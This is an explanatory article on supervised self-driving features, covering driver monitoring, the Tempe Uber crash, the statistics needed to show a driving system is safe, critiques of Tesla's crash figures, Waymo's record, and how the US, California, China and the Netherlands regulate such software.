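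Raja Krishnamoorthi, a congressman from Illinois, objected to another feature. When a Tesla detects that a driver is drowsy, it may suggest that they "stay focused with FSD". This could help if they would otherwise keep driving by hand, but it also relies on a drowsy person to supervise the software, which requires alertness.

Even a driver who isn't trying to deceive the camera can satisfy it without seeing the road. One of the two fatal BlueCruise crashes of 2024, in San Antonio, Texas, is an example. The Ford hit a stationary Honda at 74.7 mph. The car's monitor recorded the Ford driver's glances, and the NTSB published them:

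| Where the driver looked | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Central screen | 1.6 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Central screen | 1.0 |
| Road | 0.2 |

In the last five seconds, the car travelled 167 metres and the driver glanced at the road for a total of one second. No glance was long enough for the driver to recognise the danger, but each one reset the timer for the next warning. The monitor classified the driver as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. The driver of a Chevrolet ahead had seen the Honda and changed lanes just in time.

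Ford's system warned the driver only after five continuous seconds of looking away. It gave warnings 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, and the driver looked up each time. To score well with Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, a system must warn after three seconds, and must also respond when short glances away from the road add up to ten seconds within half a minute. Only a two-second look at the road resets that count. A system built to these rules would have warned the Ford driver sooner on the two long glances, and might have detected the pattern of short ones. When IIHS rated the safeguards of 14 manufacturers, nearly all did poorly, according to Motor1's *IIHS*.

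But even the European rule would not prevent the collision in the 70 mph example if the driver looked away just as the software should have braked. A warning three seconds later would leave only 2.2 seconds for the driver to look up, understand the scene and brake. Monitoring helps mainly by discouraging long glances away from the road. It also can't detect whether a driver whose eyes are on the road is paying attention to it.

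### The paid operator in Tempe

Paying someone to supervise the software does not ensure that they will intervene in time. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's automated test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A paid operator was at the wheel to take over if the software failed. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, according to ISHN's *NTSB report on deadly automated vehicle crash slams Uber for safety lack*, but did not brake in time.

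The operator was watching a video on a phone and looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash, TTNews reported. The last glance started six seconds before impact and lasted five. The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, according to the NTSB. At that speed, a car travels 17 metres in a second but needs about 22 metres to stop, so even instant braking when the operator looked up would not have stopped the car in time.

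The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and failure to guard against complacency as contributing factors. Marc Green, an expert on human perception and error, thinks the board put these in the wrong order. In *Death By Uber 4*, he argues that a loss of vigilance was inevitable after 72 routine trips on the same route. Repetition is a better explanation for a wandering mind than for watching a video. But Green is right that a company should expect operators to lose vigilance. If it knows that most people will stop watching after dozens of uneventful trips, it has to plan for that instead of relying on their good character.

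In 2013 Google let employees use a highway driving system on their commutes and filmed them. The employees had promised to pay attention, but the videos showed them using their phones, putting on make-up and napping. Google then gave up on driver assistance and decided to build cars that need no supervision, in the project that became Waymo.

### What training, breaks and a second person can add

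Professional crews have several protections that customers lack, but each helps with a different part of the problem. Training can help drivers respond faster once they are looking at the road. A driver who has practised handling failures on a closed course may not need a full second to realise that the car isn't going to brake. In the example above, saving half a second would add about 16 metres of room. Training is less likely to keep drivers interested through hundreds of uneventful hours.

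Popa reports that Dutch owners must complete a tutorial and pass a quiz before they can switch FSD on. This is better than a warning screen because the quiz checks whether drivers understand their role. But drivers who understand their role may still neglect it, since the people sleeping in the videos probably knew they weren't supposed to.

Limits on working hours reduce tiredness but would not have prevented the Tempe crash. The operator was about 45 minutes into the shift and had been operating the car for about 19 minutes, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), so the industry's baseline of a break every two hours would not yet have applied. Stricter control of phones, with someone checking the recordings, would have addressed the cause more directly.

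A second observer might have helped most. Green writes in *Death By Uber 3* that Uber had cut its crews from two people to one despite warnings from some employees. If each of two people misses one hazard in 20, and their lapses are independent, both will miss only one in 400. In practice the benefit is smaller, since both are likely to relax on the same quiet road, and each may assume that the other is watching. A passenger also needs time to shout a warning. But few operators would watch a video for long with a colleague beside them, however slowly that colleague reacts to hazards.

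None of these figures comes from an experiment, and there seems to be no good public measurement of how much risk each precaution removes. Customers get almost none of these precautions. Airports keep baggage screeners alert by inserting fake weapons into some scans, so that screeners regularly have something to find. A carmaker can't safely do the same by staging errors on public roads, so its customers get less practice at catching errors as the software improves.

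## Whether beta mileage can show that a feature is safe

Only Tesla could know how often its customers fail to correct FSD's mistakes, and even Tesla may not know. The resulting crashes are easier to count, and Tesla often cites how far its customers have driven. According to Electrek, Musk said in January 2026 that safe unsupervised driving would take about 10 billion miles of driving data, up from an earlier figure of 6 billion. Tesla's customers have since passed 10 billion miles. Those miles may well have helped Tesla train its software, but it is harder to use them to prove that the software is safe.

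### What a record without crashes proves

A feature that has driven n miles without a crash may be safe, or it may have been lucky. To allow for luck, statisticians ask how high the crash rate could be before such a record became very unlikely. If crashes happen at random, at an average rate of r per mile, the chance of having none in n miles is

e^(−rn)

This chance falls to 5%, a common threshold for "very unlikely", when

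rn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, or r ≈ 3/n

After n miles without a crash, the 95% upper limit on the crash rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

Tesla's early pilot, whose drivers were mostly employees, had covered just over 153,000 miles by March 2021. California DMV officials' notes don't include a crash count, but if there were no crashes, the upper limit on the crash rate would be 3/153,000, or one per 51,000 miles. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a rate of 3.00 crashes per million miles for human drivers in Michigan, or one per 333,000 miles. The pilot's record would therefore have been compatible with a very safe system, but also with software and drivers who together crashed six times as often as Michigan's drivers. To show that FSD Beta was no worse than Michigan's drivers, Tesla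 would have needed a million miles without a crash.

The answer also depends on which human crash rate is used for comparison. Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* gives 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles for drivers in cities where Waymo operates, or one per 246,000 miles. Collision Repair Mag reported that Tesla used to cite a human rate of one crash per 702,000 miles. A company can make its record look almost three times better by using the first figure instead of the second.

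By 26 July 2026, customers in five European countries had driven 41.9 million kilometres on highways with FSD without a collision, according to EVwire (2026). The rule therefore gave an upper limit of one collision per 14 million kilometres. Four weeks later, the total was three collisions in 65.5 million kilometres, according to *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard* (Alvarez, 2026). The new rate, one per 22 million kilometres, was above zero but well within that limit.

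Deaths are much rarer than crashes, so comparing death rates requires much more driving. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance the cars would have to drive without a death. They calculated that 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

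275 million miles is a minimum, because it is enough only if there are no deaths. A system with half the human death rate would be expected to have one or two deaths over that distance, and has only a 22% chance of having none. A company can reduce the risk of failing a good system by allowing some crashes, but then it has to drive further. The table shows this for ordinary crashes, using the Michigan rate. In each row, a feature only as safe as human drivers has a 5% chance of passing.

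| Crashes allowed | Miles required | Chance that a feature twice as safe as human drivers passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 million | 22% |
| 3 | 2.6 million | 46% |
| 10 | 5.7 million | 77% |

Customers can supply these distances more easily than paid drivers can. At the million miles a day that Musk reported in early 2023, Tesla's beta fleet would have driven 275 million miles in about nine months. That would be a strong argument for customer betas if all those miles tested the same software under conditions comparable to ordinary driving.

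### Why beta miles are hard to interpret

Miles driven before an update may not count as evidence that the updated version is safe. According to Tesla, its cars with the newer Hardware 4 computer drove 1.9 billion miles with FSD in North America in the first ten months of 2025, or about 6.3 million a day. At that rate, a version would have to stay on all those cars for about six weeks to cover 275 million miles. If engineers retrain the neural network that drives the car during that time, any part of its behaviour may change.

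Tesla's figures suggest that such changes can be large. On busy urban streets, its rate of major collisions with FSD fell by 43% between 2024 and 2025, so the 2024 record was a poor guide to the safety of the 2025 software. If an update made the driving worse, the old record would make the new software look safer than it was.

Restarting the count after every important update solves this problem but gives the company more chances to pass by luck. A version that is only as safe as human drivers has a 5% chance of a clean million miles. If a company tries ten such versions in turn, the chance that at least one passes is 40%.

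Drivers also choose when to use FSD. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman points to reports that FSD switches off in sun glare, which leaves the human to drive some of the most dangerous miles. Because of such differences, a feature that has no effect on safety could appear to prevent more than half of all crashes. This would happen if drivers had 1 crash per million easy miles and 5 per million hard miles, with or without the feature, but used it for nine easy miles to every hard one. They would have 1.4 crashes per million miles with the feature, and 3 per million by hand if that driving were half easy and half hard.

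Road type is the easiest of these differences to correct for, and Tesla publishes enough data to do it. The table compares Teslas using FSD in 2025 with manually driven Teslas that had automatic braking and other active safety features. A major collision is one that sets off an airbag or a similar restraint.

| Road | Share of FSD miles | Share of hand-driven miles | Major collisions per million miles, FSD | Major collisions per million miles, by hand |
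|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 63% | 46% | 0.118 | 0.213 |
| Main through road | 11% | 10% | 0.144 | 0.459 |
| Busy urban street | 22% | 33% | 0.383 | 0.760 |
| Local street | 4% | 11% | 0.597 | 0.999 |

Across all roads, the hand-driven cars had 2.5 times as many major collisions per mile as the cars using FSD. But a larger share of the FSD miles were on highways, where crashes per mile are less common. If the hand-driven cars had used the same mix of roads, they would have had twice as many major collisions per mile as the FSD cars. Tesla acknowledges that it cannot make similar corrections for weather, traffic or time of day, and that its comparisons are not "causal estimates from a randomized experiment".

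The collision rate also depends on how often drivers correct the software. Tesla reports one major collision for every 5.3 million miles with FSD. That figure could come from software that would cause one every 53,000 miles on its own, if drivers prevented 99 out of 100, or from software that would cause one every 5.3 million miles, if drivers prevented none. The first kind would be disastrous in a driverless taxi, but the collision rate alone is not enough to tell the two apart.

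### What simulation, near misses and stricter rules can add

In a simulator, engineers can let the software fail without anyone correcting it, and can make rare dangers common. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe how to make dangers more common in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*. They make other simulated cars behave dangerously more often than real ones do, then give each resulting crash a correspondingly smaller weight so that the estimated crash rate isn't distorted.

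Suppose another car cuts in dangerously in one of every 10,000 real encounters, and the self-driving car crashes in 1% of those cases, or once per million encounters. In a simulator, engineers can make the cut-in happen in one of every ten encounters, 1,000 times the real rate. In 100,000 simulated encounters they will see about 100 crashes. Because cut-ins are 1,000 times too frequent, each crash counts as a thousandth of a crash, so the estimate is 0.1 crashes per 100,000 encounters, or one per million. An ordinary simulation of the same length would probably have contained no crashes.

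Liu and colleagues used this method on Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, and estimated that it would crash once every 332 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. They also found that the software got stuck at certain roundabouts, a problem its developers then fixed. The simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, close to the real Michigan rate of 3.00. This supports the model of ordinary traffic, though the researchers had calibrated the model to real crash data, and other road users may behave differently around an automated car.

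The researchers also gave the software 14 tests of basic skills, such as turning left across traffic, and failed it on a skill if it collided once. It passed six. It failed the left-turn test because it collided in some cases, though fewer than 3% of them. When the researchers tried two of the skill tests on a real track with a Tesla running FSD 12.5.5, the car passed both. This shows that outsiders can test a car without access to its software, but two tests can't establish that FSD is safe.

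Near misses happen much more often than crashes, so counting them also gives more information per mile. If a car has 100 emergency-braking events for every crash, engineers can measure a change in the braking rate over about a hundredth of the distance. But this is useful only if fewer near misses mean proportionately fewer crashes. In North America, FSD had 74–84% fewer automatic emergency-braking events than hand-driven Teslas, depending on the road, but only 40–69% fewer major collisions. In Europe, emergency braking was 13.8 times rarer with FSD, while collisions were 4.1 times rarer, according to Alvarez. A company that relied on near misses would have expected a much larger drop in collisions than it got. One possible reason is that when the cameras fail to detect an obstacle, neither FSD nor the emergency brakes respond, so the car records no near miss before it crashes.

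Stricter rules for ending a test can prevent some of the errors that come from luck. The company could set the mileage and the permitted number of crashes beforehand, count a takeover as a crash if the car crashes in a simulation without it, and restart the count after any update that affects driving. If it expects to try ten versions, it could also divide the 5% risk of a false pass among them, so that each version would need about 1.8 million miles without a crash instead of 1 million. These rules would delay some good software, and they can't correct for drivers who use the feature only when the road is easy.

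### Tesla's safety claims and the Reuters investigation

In its most prominent claims, Tesla compares FSD with the average American driver. In July 2025 its finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, said that "a car on FSD being 10x safer" would help to sell cars. In November Musk showed shareholders a chart claiming 85% fewer crashes, or roughly one-seventh as many. By February 2026 Tesla was reporting 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles with FSD in North America, or one per 5.3 million miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. Tesla compared this with one per 660,000 miles for the average driver, a rate about eight times as high.

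On 28 May 2026 Reuters published an investigation of these figures. It asked 11 traffic-safety researchers to review Tesla's method, and 10 of them called the result misleading marketing. Their most serious objection was that Tesla counted only crashes in which an airbag inflated in its own cars, but compared them with national data on crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed. Airbags don't inflate in many tow-away crashes. If they inflated in a third of Tesla's, its cars would look three times as safe as other cars even if both had tow-away crashes at the same rate.

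Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician now at the University of Michigan, redid the calculation for Reuters using airbag crashes for both FSD and human drivers. The tenfold advantage shrank to about threefold. Two other researchers checked the result. The comparison had other flaws, so Benedetti did not conclude that FSD was three times as safe as a human driver.

One problem with comparing FSD with the average American vehicle is the age of the cars. Teslas are 4.1 years old on average and American vehicles 12.8, so many of the other vehicles lack features such as automatic emergency braking. Koopman told Reuters that the comparison was like boasting that a jet is faster than a World War II bomber. He also calculated how much difference this makes on highways. Tesla's November 2025 report gave 8.9 million miles per major collision with FSD, 5 million for hand-driven Teslas with active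 safety features and 1.5 million for the average American vehicle. FSD therefore went 5.9 times as far between major collisions as the average vehicle, but 1.8 times as far as the hand-driven Teslas.

Tesla also attributes a crash to FSD only if the feature was on in the five seconds before it, whereas NHTSA requires companies to report a crash if the feature was on in the 30 seconds before it. So if a driver takes over from a bad manoeuvre and crashes eight seconds later, Tesla counts the crash as hand-driven. Koopman adds that a violent crash can destroy the equipment that reports it, and he knows of several fatal crashes from which Tesla says it never received data. Tesla's figures could therefore omit some of the worst crashes, though this should affect hand-driven Teslas too.

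Tesla did not respond to Reuters' detailed questions. It had already changed its method once, in November 2025, when it stopped counting FSD together with Autopilot, which people use mainly on highways, but it kept the tow-away comparison. Tesla's website says tow-away crashes are the closest match in severity among the federal sources it considered, since most crashes in the broader database of police reports only damage property. This explains Tesla's choice of database, but not why it didn't use the separate count of airbag crashes in the federal data.

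The website also says that federal sources do not divide the national rate into highway and other driving as Tesla does, so Tesla estimated the split from its own manually driven cars. Tesla also used its own cars to estimate the national rate of minor collisions. It concedes that its assumptions may raise or lower the national average, but calls the improvement "clear and undeniable".

#### What the data labelers saw

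Reuters also interviewed a former Tesla self-driving engineer and nine former data labelers, who marked up video from customers' cars to train the software. Seven of the labelers said they wouldn't trust FSD to drive them. Former employees described cars that failed to pull over for emergency vehicles and one that hit a concrete wall after failing to brake on a freeway exit. Three said a restricted group, nicknamed the "trauma team", reviewed near misses with pedestrians.

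Labelers see clips that Tesla has selected, often because something went wrong, so their experience can't show how often FSD fails. Reuters did not see the videos, but two of the former employees recalled drivers taking over at the last second when FSD had not recognised people on a crossing. Such incidents are missing from collision statistics because the driver prevented the collision.

Tesla has a more relevant figure, the number of miles between interventions, which was displayed on two large screens in the labelers' office in Utah. One former employee said it "would go up and down like the stock market", with no consistent improvement. Tesla could answer this account by publishing the figure for each version, along with its definition of an intervention.

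#### The senators' letter

In a letter of 16 June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to examine Tesla's claims (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). They asked whether the agency had evaluated the claims independently, whether it had requested the underlying data from Tesla, and why it let Tesla redact so much from its crash reports. They also pointed out that NHTSA does not make companies report how far their vehicles drive. Without those distances, the agency cannot calculate a crash rate from the number of crashes. The senators asked it to collect mileage by road type, as well as reports of traffic violations and other incidents that don't end in a crash.

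They set a deadline of 6 July. No reply from NHTSA appears to be public. The agency had referred Reuters' questions about Tesla's claims to the Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising. The commission declined to comment.

#### What remains of the claim

Stan (2026) reports in *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data* that Tesla also presented its self-published figures to regulators in Sweden and the Netherlands. But the company has published a better comparison for Europe, which compares FSD with hand-driven Teslas and counts crashes the same way for both. This removes the tow-away error and much of the difference in age. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, says in its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* that before approving FSD, it verified an earlier set of Tesla's data and had its own experts review the analysis. The FSD data in that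 set came from test vehicles driven in Europe, so the review did not cover the later results from customers.

By 24 August 2026, European customers had driven 102.1 million kilometres with FSD and had 12 collisions. Hand-driven Teslas had 627 collisions in 1,295.7 million kilometres, a rate 4.1 times as high. A month earlier, Tesla had put the ratio at 5.2. Adjusting for FSD's larger share of highway driving lowers the ratio from 4.1 to about 3.4. With only 12 FSD collisions, chance could also make the ratio much higher or lower.

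The North American data are more reliable because they include 382 major collisions involving FSD. After the adjustment for road type, hand-driven Teslas had about twice as many per mile. If FSD had no benefit, the hand-driven miles would have to be about twice as dangerous for other reasons, such as worse weather, heavier traffic, older cars or more careless drivers. This is possible, particularly since the FSD group includes only cars with the newer computer and the hand-driven group apparently includes older ones. Still, the figures make it unlikely that supervised FSD greatly increases airbag crashes. They do not support the claim that it is seven or ten times as safe as a human driver.

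Critics, too, can compare crash figures that count different things. In February, Fortune (2026) reported 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles of Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin, or one per 57,000 miles, and compared this with Tesla's figure of one minor collision per 229,000 miles for an average driver. The robotaxis appeared to crash four times as often. But Tesla counts a minor collision only if the impact changes the car's speed by at least 8 km/h (about 5 mph), while robotaxi companies must report any contact that causes damage, however slight. In 41% of the collisions Waymo has reported under the same rules, excluding those involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, neither vehicle's speed changed by even 1 mph. The Austin record may still be poor, but Fortune's comparison exaggerates the gap.

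### Counts by volunteers

Tesla doesn't publish its intervention rates, so some owners track their own. On the FSD Community Tracker website, volunteers log their drives, report when they took over and mark which takeovers were critical. The results are separated by software version, and the volunteers have no duty to make Tesla look good.

They also depend heavily on who takes part and what they choose to record. Volunteers tend to be enthusiasts, who may know which junctions to avoid or may seek out difficult ones to test a new version. People may log a frightening trip and forget a dull one. If 10 trips in 100 include a critical takeover, and owners log all 10 but only half of the others, the share of trips with a critical takeover rises from 10% to 18% in the logs. Owners who prefer to share perfect drives will lower that share.

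Volunteers also differ about which takeovers are critical, and small samples add to the uncertainty. If volunteers report 5 critical takeovers in 10,000 miles, the average is one per 2,000 miles, but the plausible range runs from about one per 860 to one per 6,200. An apparent doubling between two versions can therefore easily be chance. The counts are most useful when the same people drive the same routes before and after an update, but even then they can't show how many dangerous mistakes the drivers missed.

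### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's driverless taxis have nobody at the wheel to prevent a crash, so their record measures the system much more directly. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%, from 3.77 to 0.67 per million miles. It also calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. These figures include crashes regardless of fault.

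Waymo bases its human benchmark on police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the cities where it operates, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, because a mile in a crowded city centre is more dangerous than one in a quiet suburb. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates people never report to the police.

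Each step is reasonable, but each affects the result. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. Leaving out San Francisco instead would make it about 73%. That city's adjusted benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, over three times as high as Phoenix's, and it supplies more than half of all the human crashes in the comparison. Without both the city and the correction, the reduction is still about 60%, so Waymo's advantage is unlikely to depend on a single favourable assumption.

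The improvement also varies by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with the 404 the benchmark predicted. It had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with a predicted 169, and these made up nearly half of its remaining injury crashes.

Fortune (2026) quoted an article from early 2026 in which David Zipper of MIT wrote that "we don't yet know" whether a robotaxi trip is safer than an equivalent human one. The case for Waymo has since become stronger, because independent researchers have reached a similar result to the company's. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the insurers' research institute IIHS, reports on a study of about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. The researchers judged from each crash description whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. By that standard, Waymo had 68%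 fewer crashes than human drivers. The reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin Waymo's rate was 4% higher, although the sample was small.

The two analyses can't be compared directly, because IIHS counted less severe crashes over an earlier period. But the gap between their San Francisco results, where Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes, is a reason to be cautious about the exact percentages.

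Neither result applies to every road. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) see it as a limitation that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. Waymo's comparison also covers only surface streets, so it provides no evidence about the freeways where its cars entered closed lanes in 2026. The 271.3 million miles come from many software versions, so even an excellent average over several years doesn't rule out a new fault in the latest update.

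Waymo calls these data "retrospective validation" and uses its safety case to decide whether a version is ready. Before driverless service began, it could only predict such a record, partly by simulating what would have happened without each takeover. By the rule of three, it needed about 800,000 driverless miles without an injury crash to show that its crash rate was below its human benchmark, and 14 million without a serious-injury crash to show the same for those crashes. By June 2026, two years after opening its service to everyone in San Francisco, Waymo had reached 271.3 million miles, still slightly short of Kalra and Paddock's figure for deaths.

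Tesla has much less evidence so far. Even if nobody was injured in the 380,000 miles that its robotaxis had driven without a supervisor by July 2026, that record would rule out only rates above one injury crash per 127,000 miles, about twice the human rate in Waymo's benchmark. Former employees told Reuters that Tesla also trained its software extensively on particular streets in Austin, so a good record there may not carry over to other cities. The billions of miles that customers have supervised can't provide the missing evidence, because a person was there to prevent crashes. Tesla can get it only by sending more cars onto public roads with nobody at the wheel.

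## Whether permission should come before release

A company can gather the best evidence about its driving software only by putting it on public roads, so governments have to decide what the company must show first. American federal law leaves that judgement to the carmaker and lets the regulator act afterwards. The European Union uses a system called type approval, in which an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can buy it. China has long required approval for new models, and in 2025 it tightened its control over software updates.

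| | Before a Level 2 release | Before a driverless release | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | The maker certifies the car; no standard covers how the software drives | The same, unless the car lacks controls that the standards require | Crash reports, investigations, recalls |
| California | No permit | Permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public use | The state can suspend or restrict a permit |
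| China | Approval of the model, then a filing or a permit for each update | A permit | Crash reports within 24 or 48 hours, quarterly data, recalls |
| European Union | Type approval, or a provisional exemption for new technology | Type approval | Regular reports to the approving authority |
| Britain | Type approval | Authorisation or, for pilot services, a permit | Investigation, fines, suspension |

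### Self-certification in the United States

American carmakers declare that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover features such as brakes, lights and airbags. The law requires these standards to be objective and specific, according to *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation*, a briefing from the American law firm Sidley. The braking standard, for example, sets a maximum stopping distance. But no federal standard tests whether a car can turn left across traffic or stop at a red light. NHTSA's head has said the agency is working towards "truly objective performance requirements" for automated vehicles.

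Tesla could therefore release FSD Beta in 2020 without giving NHTSA any test results. The agency's powers matter mostly once software is on the road. Since 2021 it has required companies to report certain crashes involving Level 2 and automated systems. It can also demand documents, and it can order a recall if it finds a defect that creates an unreasonable risk.

The American agency therefore has to show that a feature is dangerous before it can force it off the road, whereas under European type approval the company has to show that the feature is safe enough before releasing it. This difference matters most for a new feature, when nobody has much evidence either way.

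### California's permits and the Level 2 exception

California requires one permit to test automated vehicles with a safety driver, another to test them with nobody at the wheel, and a third to offer them to the public. Its DMV can suspend a permit, as it did with Cruise's, or restrict it, as it did when it took Waymo off the freeways. Since July 2026, state law has also let police issue a notice of noncompliance to the company when an automated car breaks a traffic rule. None of this applies to Level 2 systems, so whether these rules covered FSD Beta depended on whether it really was Level 2.

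State law defines an autonomous vehicle by its "capability" to drive without a person controlling or monitoring it. Tesla could argue that FSD Beta lacked this capability because it needed constant monitoring. But Smith points out that every automated system needs a human supervisor during development, and the legislature wrote rules specifically for testing autonomous vehicles with a driver. Those rules would apply to nothing if supervision took a car outside the law. Smith suggests that an unfinished system can be capable of driving before it can drive safely, much as some children can drive, but not safely.

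The best argument for Tesla is technical, and Smith acknowledges it. California's regulations cite an older edition of SAE's standard, which doesn't say that a supervised test vehicle can still count as Level 4.

In JURIST, Widen and Koopman based their argument on Tesla's statement that it had designed FSD for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". SAE assigns levels according to what the developer intends the finished feature to do. Tesla wrote in letters to the DMV that the final release would be Level 2, but Widen and Koopman found no unambiguous statement in them that the beta was also Level 2.

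Smith, Widen and Koopman all thought Tesla was breaking California's rules, but they disagreed about which ones. Smith treated the customers as test drivers, because the law lets a company designate test drivers who aren't its employees or contractors. Widen and Koopman replied, in effect, that under the DMV's regulations such drivers drive the company's vehicles, not their own. On their reading, the beta was legally a deployment, for which Tesla had apparently never sought a permit.

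The DMV at first accepted Tesla's classification. In January 2022 it told the company it was reconsidering, partly because of videos of dangerous driving, but it never publicly required a permit for the beta. Instead, in December 2025 it adopted a judge's finding that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading. In February 2026 it dropped its threat to suspend Tesla's licence to sell cars after the company changed its marketing.

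Smith's reading of the law seems better, because it gives the rules on supervised testing something to regulate. But a rule based on the developer's ambitions is awkward policy, because a cyclist's risk depends on how the car drives and how well somebody supervises it, and a company can always revise its stated intentions. California could instead require a permit for any software that steers through city junctions by itself, whatever its level. The present exception makes sense only if drivers reliably correct Level 2 software, and the research on supervision gives little reason to assume they do.

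### China's notice and the reported ban on customer tests

China's rules apply directly to Level 2. On 25 February 2025 its industry ministry and market regulator issued a joint notice, which the law firm CMS explains in *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission*. The notice requires carmakers to test driver assistance sufficiently and specify its limits. When they apply for approval of a model, they must submit supporting material such as test reports and promise in writing that it is truthful.

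The carmaker must then file each software update with the authorities. It also needs a permit before sending an update that changes autonomous driving functions or the car's main technical parameters, which now include details of its driver assistance. Updates that repair a defect fall under the recall rules, so that companies can't quietly fix dangerous faults.

The notice also gives Chinese regulators data that NHTSA lacks. A company must report a crash within 48 hours, or within 24 if somebody is hurt or killed. Every quarter, it must report how many cars have driver assistance and the total time and distance they have driven with it on, so the authorities can calculate a crash rate.

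The penalties are fairly mild. The notice sets none of its own. Under the general recall rules CMS lists, a company that keeps failing to update its filed information can be fined up to 30,000 yuan (about $4,000). A company that refuses to cooperate with a defect investigation can be fined up to 1 million yuan and, in severe cases, lose its licence.

A month after the notice, on 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a roadside barrier and all three people in it died. According to the manufacturer's account in Xiao (2025), *Chinese Regulator Forbids Carmakers From Overhyping Smart Driving Features*, the car was travelling at 116 km/h with driver assistance on when it detected a construction barrier and warned the driver, who took over and slowed to 97 km/h. Hard braking takes off that much speed in about three-quarters of a second, so the driver may have had very little time. The feature was already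 a regular product, so the crash is better evidence about sudden handovers than about beta tests.

The ministry met carmakers on 16 April. According to Xiao, it then announced that they must test driver assistance rigorously, define its limits clearly, and inform consumers without exaggeration. Neither Xiao nor *China is reining in smart driving tech weeks after fatal crash*, a Bloomberg report in The Star, mentions any reference to tests with customers in the published statement.

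Reports of a ban on such tests come from leaked minutes and unnamed sources. One person familiar with the discussions told Bloomberg that officials had said carmakers should not hold test events with customers before a product was final. The ministry did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment. Later accounts were less careful. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group in Brussels, headlined its 2025 article *China bans public beta testing of automated driving systems*, but attributed the news to media reports in the text. Sidley wrote a year later that the ministry had "announced" a ban on unregulated public testing.

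Officials probably did give the instruction, since it fits the February notice and ended a well-known practice. But without an official text, outsiders can't tell what counts as a final product or whether there are exceptions. The February notice allows supervised trials. After a model gets its permit, the carmaker sends the market regulator a plan for further tests and a risk assessment, and the regulator guides the work. Carmakers can also still release an approved version in batches, as Tesla began to do in December 2026.

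China is also writing mandatory standards. The ministry published a draft for Level 2 in September 2025, and consultation on a second, for Levels 3 and 4, closed on 13 April 2026. The second draft would require an automated system to be at least as safe as "a competent and attentive human driver". The company would have to write a safety case and let inspectors examine it. Sidley objects that the draft is full of words such as "appropriate" and "sufficient", which leave the approving official a lot of discretion. The draft also contains more numerical limits for Level 3 than for Level 4, where no human is there to help.

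The draft borrows heavily from international rules that a United Nations forum was then preparing. The forum adopted them in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The draft UN rules relied more on safety management, safety cases and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks, according to a session report published by GlobalAutoRegs.

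### How the Netherlands approved FSD

Under European type approval, the authority of one member state normally checks a vehicle type against common rules, and its approval is then valid throughout the Union. FSD did not fit these rules, mainly because drivers can take their hands off the wheel on ordinary roads. Tesla therefore applied for the exemption for new technology in Article 39 of the EU's type-approval regulation. The applicant must show that the technology is at least as safe as the existing rules require. One country can then approve it provisionally for its own roads, other countries may accept that approval, and the member states vote on whether to extend it to the whole Union. Ford used the same article for BlueCruise, its hands-free system for motorways, according to the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW.

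RDW examined FSD for more than 18 months before approving it on 10 April 2026. Its testing took over 3,000 hours and included more than 1,000 runs on tracks and public roads, in busy cities and in extreme weather. RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometres that Tesla's test vehicles had driven with FSD in Europe. According to Electrek (2026), Tesla's own programme included over 4,500 track scenarios and more than 13,000 ride-alongs with customers, and the company submitted documents on more than 400 requirements. These customers rode as passengers, so they didn't have to supervise the software as American beta testers did.

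No American authority required anything like this before FSD's release. But it is a fairly small statistical test. By the rule of three, 1.8 million kilometres without a crash would barely show that supervised FSD crashes no more often than Michigan's drivers, and is much too short a distance to compare deaths. Tesla's test drivers also probably paid more attention than ordinary owners do.

In April, RDW wrote that strict monitoring of the driver made FSD "safer than other driver assistance systems", but in June it wrote only that FSD was "at least as safe as" them, which is all the exemption requires. RDW has since made Tesla report every month instead of every year. In June it said that nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands without any "relevant incidents", a term it did not define.

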